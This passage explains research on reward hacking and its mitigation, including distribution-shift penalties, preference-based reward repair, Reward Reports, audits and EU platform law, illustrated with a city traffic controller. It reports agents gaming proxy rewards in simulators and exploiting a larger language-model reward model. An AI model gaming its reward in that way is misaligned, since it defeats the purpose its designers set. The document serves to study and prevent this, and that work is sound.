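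The theorem gives a minimum for the true improvement:

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In words, the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus a deduction for unfamiliar behaviour, all divided by the correlation. The deduction depends on $\chi^2$ (chi-squared), which measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions. The theorem applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy does.

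Suppose a controller spends 10% of its time in situations that make up 1% of ordinary driving, and otherwise keeps the ordinary pattern. Then $\chi^2$ is 0.82 and its square root is 0.90. If the correlation is 0.6, the proxy must rise by more than 0.72 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain. At a correlation of 0.95, the threshold is 0.28 standard deviations.

The agent can therefore maximise

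$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.8 times the proxy's standard deviation when $r = 0.6$ and 0.31 times when $r = 0.95$, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The right-hand side of the theorem is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises it can't have a lower true reward than the base policy, though it may not have a higher one.

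Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in the traffic and pandemic simulators from the earlier experiments. These are the true rewards, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, best penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

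In both cases the penalty prevented reward hacking. Penalties achieved about 84% of the possible gain (the gap between the first and last rows) in the traffic simulation and 21% in the pandemic simulation. They achieved about 86% in the diabetes simulator. There, Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the true objective and cost as the proxy, the reverse of the earlier experiment.

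The usual penalty for language models compares the trained policy's actions with the base policy's in each situation, but not how often each situation arises. Training with this penalty failed to improve on the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes simulators. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at every step, each action looks almost normal, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how much time each policy spends in each situation, which they have to estimate with a second neural network.

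They also prefer $\chi^2$ to the more common *KL divergence* because it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Each time the agent does something that it does 100 times as often as the base policy would, it adds 99 to $\chi^2$ but only 4.6 to KL divergence. But a KL penalty on situations gave the best pandemic result, −10.24, against −10.68 for the best $\chi^2$ penalty. The theory explains why such penalties can work but doesn't always identify the best one.

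The figures also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Each is the median of five training runs at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A city that can't measure true reward would have to set the weight from an estimate of $r$, perhaps obtained by asking residents to rate a sample of ordinary hours and comparing their ratings with the proxy. In the experiments, however, penalties based on situations worked across a fairly wide range of weights, so a rough estimate might be good enough.

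For a language model, the base policy scored 16.4 on the "true" reward, training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, and training with the $\chi^2$ penalty gave 16.9. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that agents could also hack it with enough optimisation. The small gain over the base policy therefore doesn't establish that people would prefer the answers.

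### When ordinary behaviour is the problem

Suppose the city's current timetable makes pedestrians wait exactly 90 seconds at every crossing, at all hours. Residents hate this, but because the wait never varies, their ratings of different hours depend only on car traffic. Car delay might then have a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings, so it would count as an excellent proxy under the formula. Under the theorem, the controller also couldn't change the wait, because no ordinary hour had a different one. This would protect pedestrians from a three-minute wait, but it would also rule out a 30-second one.

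The definition of reward hacking also favours the status quo. A controller that makes a terrible timetable slightly better is not reward hacking, even if it misses most of the improvement available. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalised policy was not reward hacking by this definition, but it missed 79% of the possible gain. One likely reason is that the best restrictions were very different from the base policy's, so an agent that had to stay close to the base policy couldn't find them.

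The council could reduce this problem by changing the base policy before it trains the controller. If it tried waits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds at different crossings for a month, the data would include better timetables as well as worse ones. Residents' ratings would probably show that car delay was a weaker proxy than it had seemed. But this helps only with changes that the council thinks of and is willing to try.

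### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the same complaint, that penalties need a base policy that already performs well. They use the base policy as something to compare the agent with, and don't require the agent to stay near it. Their method, *preference-based reward repair*, keeps the proxy that people wrote and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

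$$R_{\text{repaired}} = R_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

The correction is a neural network that can assign a different adjustment to each step of a run. It starts at zero, and each round of repair works as follows:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record some of its runs and some runs of the base policy.
3. Show people pairs of runs, one from each, and ask which they prefer.
4. Adjust $g$ so that the repaired reward agrees with their answers.

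In the earlier highway example, the average speed was 28.6 metres per second when a car stayed stopped on the ramp and 27 when it merged. Suppose the proxy scores each run by its average speed. Under the usual model of preferences, this 1.6-point difference implies only a 17% chance that a person will prefer the run in which the car merges. If people consistently prefer that run, the proxy is wrong. Correcting the proxy by subtracting 5 points from the run with the stopped car raises the predicted chance to 97%.

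Adding 5 points to the better run would fit the answers equally well, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discourage this because it could reward mistakes that human drivers make in that run. Their training objective favours lowering the worse run's score instead. It also discourages changes where the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, so that fixing one fault doesn't damage the rest of the reward. They weaken both preferences over successive rounds in case either is wrong for a particular proxy.

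The choice of which pairs of runs people compare matters as much as the training objective. Pairing a run from the agent with one from the base policy lets people see whatever loophole the agent has just found alongside more normal behaviour. Other methods select the pairs for which the learned reward is most uncertain, and may use many comparisons without reaching the loophole.

The method matched or beat every alternative, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and a toy world about watering tomatoes. After only two repairs, it was well ahead in all of them except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. The final policies were better than the base policy in all four. The method also matched or beat the alternatives when the base policy started from random settings. These results are averages of three training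 runs.

A program, not a person, produced the preferences between runs by applying the true reward with some random error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that asking experts for so many judgments would have been too expensive. The judgments would also be hard to make, because a diabetes run has 5,760 steps and a pandemic run has 192. A viewer might notice an obvious emergency but miss a slow rise in risk.

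The researchers also tested noisier preferences, but random noise is easier to deal with than a shared blind spot. If nobody watching the traffic runs can see air pollution, the learned reward won't account for it, however many comparisons they make. Residents who want different things would also rank the same pair of runs differently, so the council would need to combine their preferences using one of the aggregation methods discussed earlier before learning from them.

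A repaired reward is still a proxy, so training on it for longer can make results worse. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators but eventually got worse in the diabetes simulator. The council should therefore ask for new comparisons whenever it trains the controller for longer or replaces it with a more capable one.

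### Records and measures outside the reward

Somebody has to ask for those comparisons and have the authority to change the reward afterwards. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for general-purpose AI, distinguishes verification from validation, which an organisation can easily confuse. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. A controller that cuts car delay as instructed passes verification, but it fails validation if pedestrians can't cross the road.

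Gilbert assigns AI designers to examine the model, transport planners to examine how the system performs, and public utilities commissions to examine how it affects city life. He also proposes "AI clinics" where people could consider such questions together while building real systems.

In 2022 he and several co-authors, including Nathan Lambert and Sarah Dean, proposed *Reward Reports* to give such bodies something to examine. A Reward Report states what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, whom it affects and how they will judge it. The designers update it whenever they change the system or learn more about its effects. One worked example is a traffic controller. A Reward Report on Facebook's 2018 ranking would have recorded wellbeing as the announced purpose, and readers could have asked why the target was comments. The proposal did not include a test of whether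 teams that keep such reports correct their objectives any sooner.

A report is more useful if it includes measures that the system does not optimise, such as the yearly survey of residents suggested earlier. Within months of the 2018 change, Facebook's surveys showed that users were dissatisfied, but nobody had a duty to act on the results.

A measure also stops being independent if the council uses it to choose between systems, because the winner's score probably includes some error in its favour, as with the 1,000 simulated timing plans. The council should survey residents again after making its choice, and judge the controller by the second survey.

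### Audits and appeals

Song and colleagues list methods for outside audits as a research priority, because good standard tests are hard to design and auditors need secure access to systems that companies want to protect. They give no evidence that audits lead companies to change their objectives. Better evidence comes from narrower systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. At Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, the error rate for this group was 31%.

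Publicity probably helped, although the study can't rule out that the three companies were already improving their software. The companies had no reason to defend their errors, since everyone agreed that the software should classify faces correctly. A platform would have a reason to resist an audit that recommended accepting less engagement, because it wants that engagement.

Laws that require audits can fail to produce them. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a rule requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and co-authors checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 audits. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the rule covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of those without a published audit were breaking it.

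Appeals can reveal errors that no auditor thought to look for, because the people who bring them know their own cases. But correcting one case doesn't necessarily correct the objective. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme looked for overpaid welfare by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned 1,000 a fortnight all year, and so to owe money. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly found that such debts had no legal basis. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department neither challenged them in court nor stopped using the method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a test case.

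The appeals helped the people who brought them, but everyone else waited more than two years. A council could avoid this delay by having engineers review the reward function whenever, say, five successful complaints about the controller have the same cause.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes several of these practices legal duties for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, children, and physical and mental wellbeing. They must consider the design of their recommendation systems in this assessment and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing the ranking. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, give approved researchers access to data, let users challenge moderation decisions,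 and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The TikTok Lite case is the clearest sign that the law can change what a platform rewards. In April 2024 TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain, with a programme that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings within weeks, citing the risk of addiction, especially among children. TikTok suspended the programme two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

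That was a new feature, which TikTok could drop easily. Forcing a platform to change the objective of its main feed is much harder. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and poor access for researchers. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and its recommendation system, broke the law because it was addictive. Such findings can push a platform to change its design, but they don't measure whether users are better off.

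The duty to offer a feed without profiling may also have less effect than it seems to, because people who switch to a chronological feed can keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed, as in the 2026 experiment on X.

The law also lets the platform choose its objective. A company can continue to maximise engagement if it assesses the risks and takes reasonable steps to reduce them. It hires and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid a harsh verdict. A city that imposed similar duties on its traffic controller could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning the audit to an office that the council cannot dismiss and that can require the council to respond publicly to its findings.
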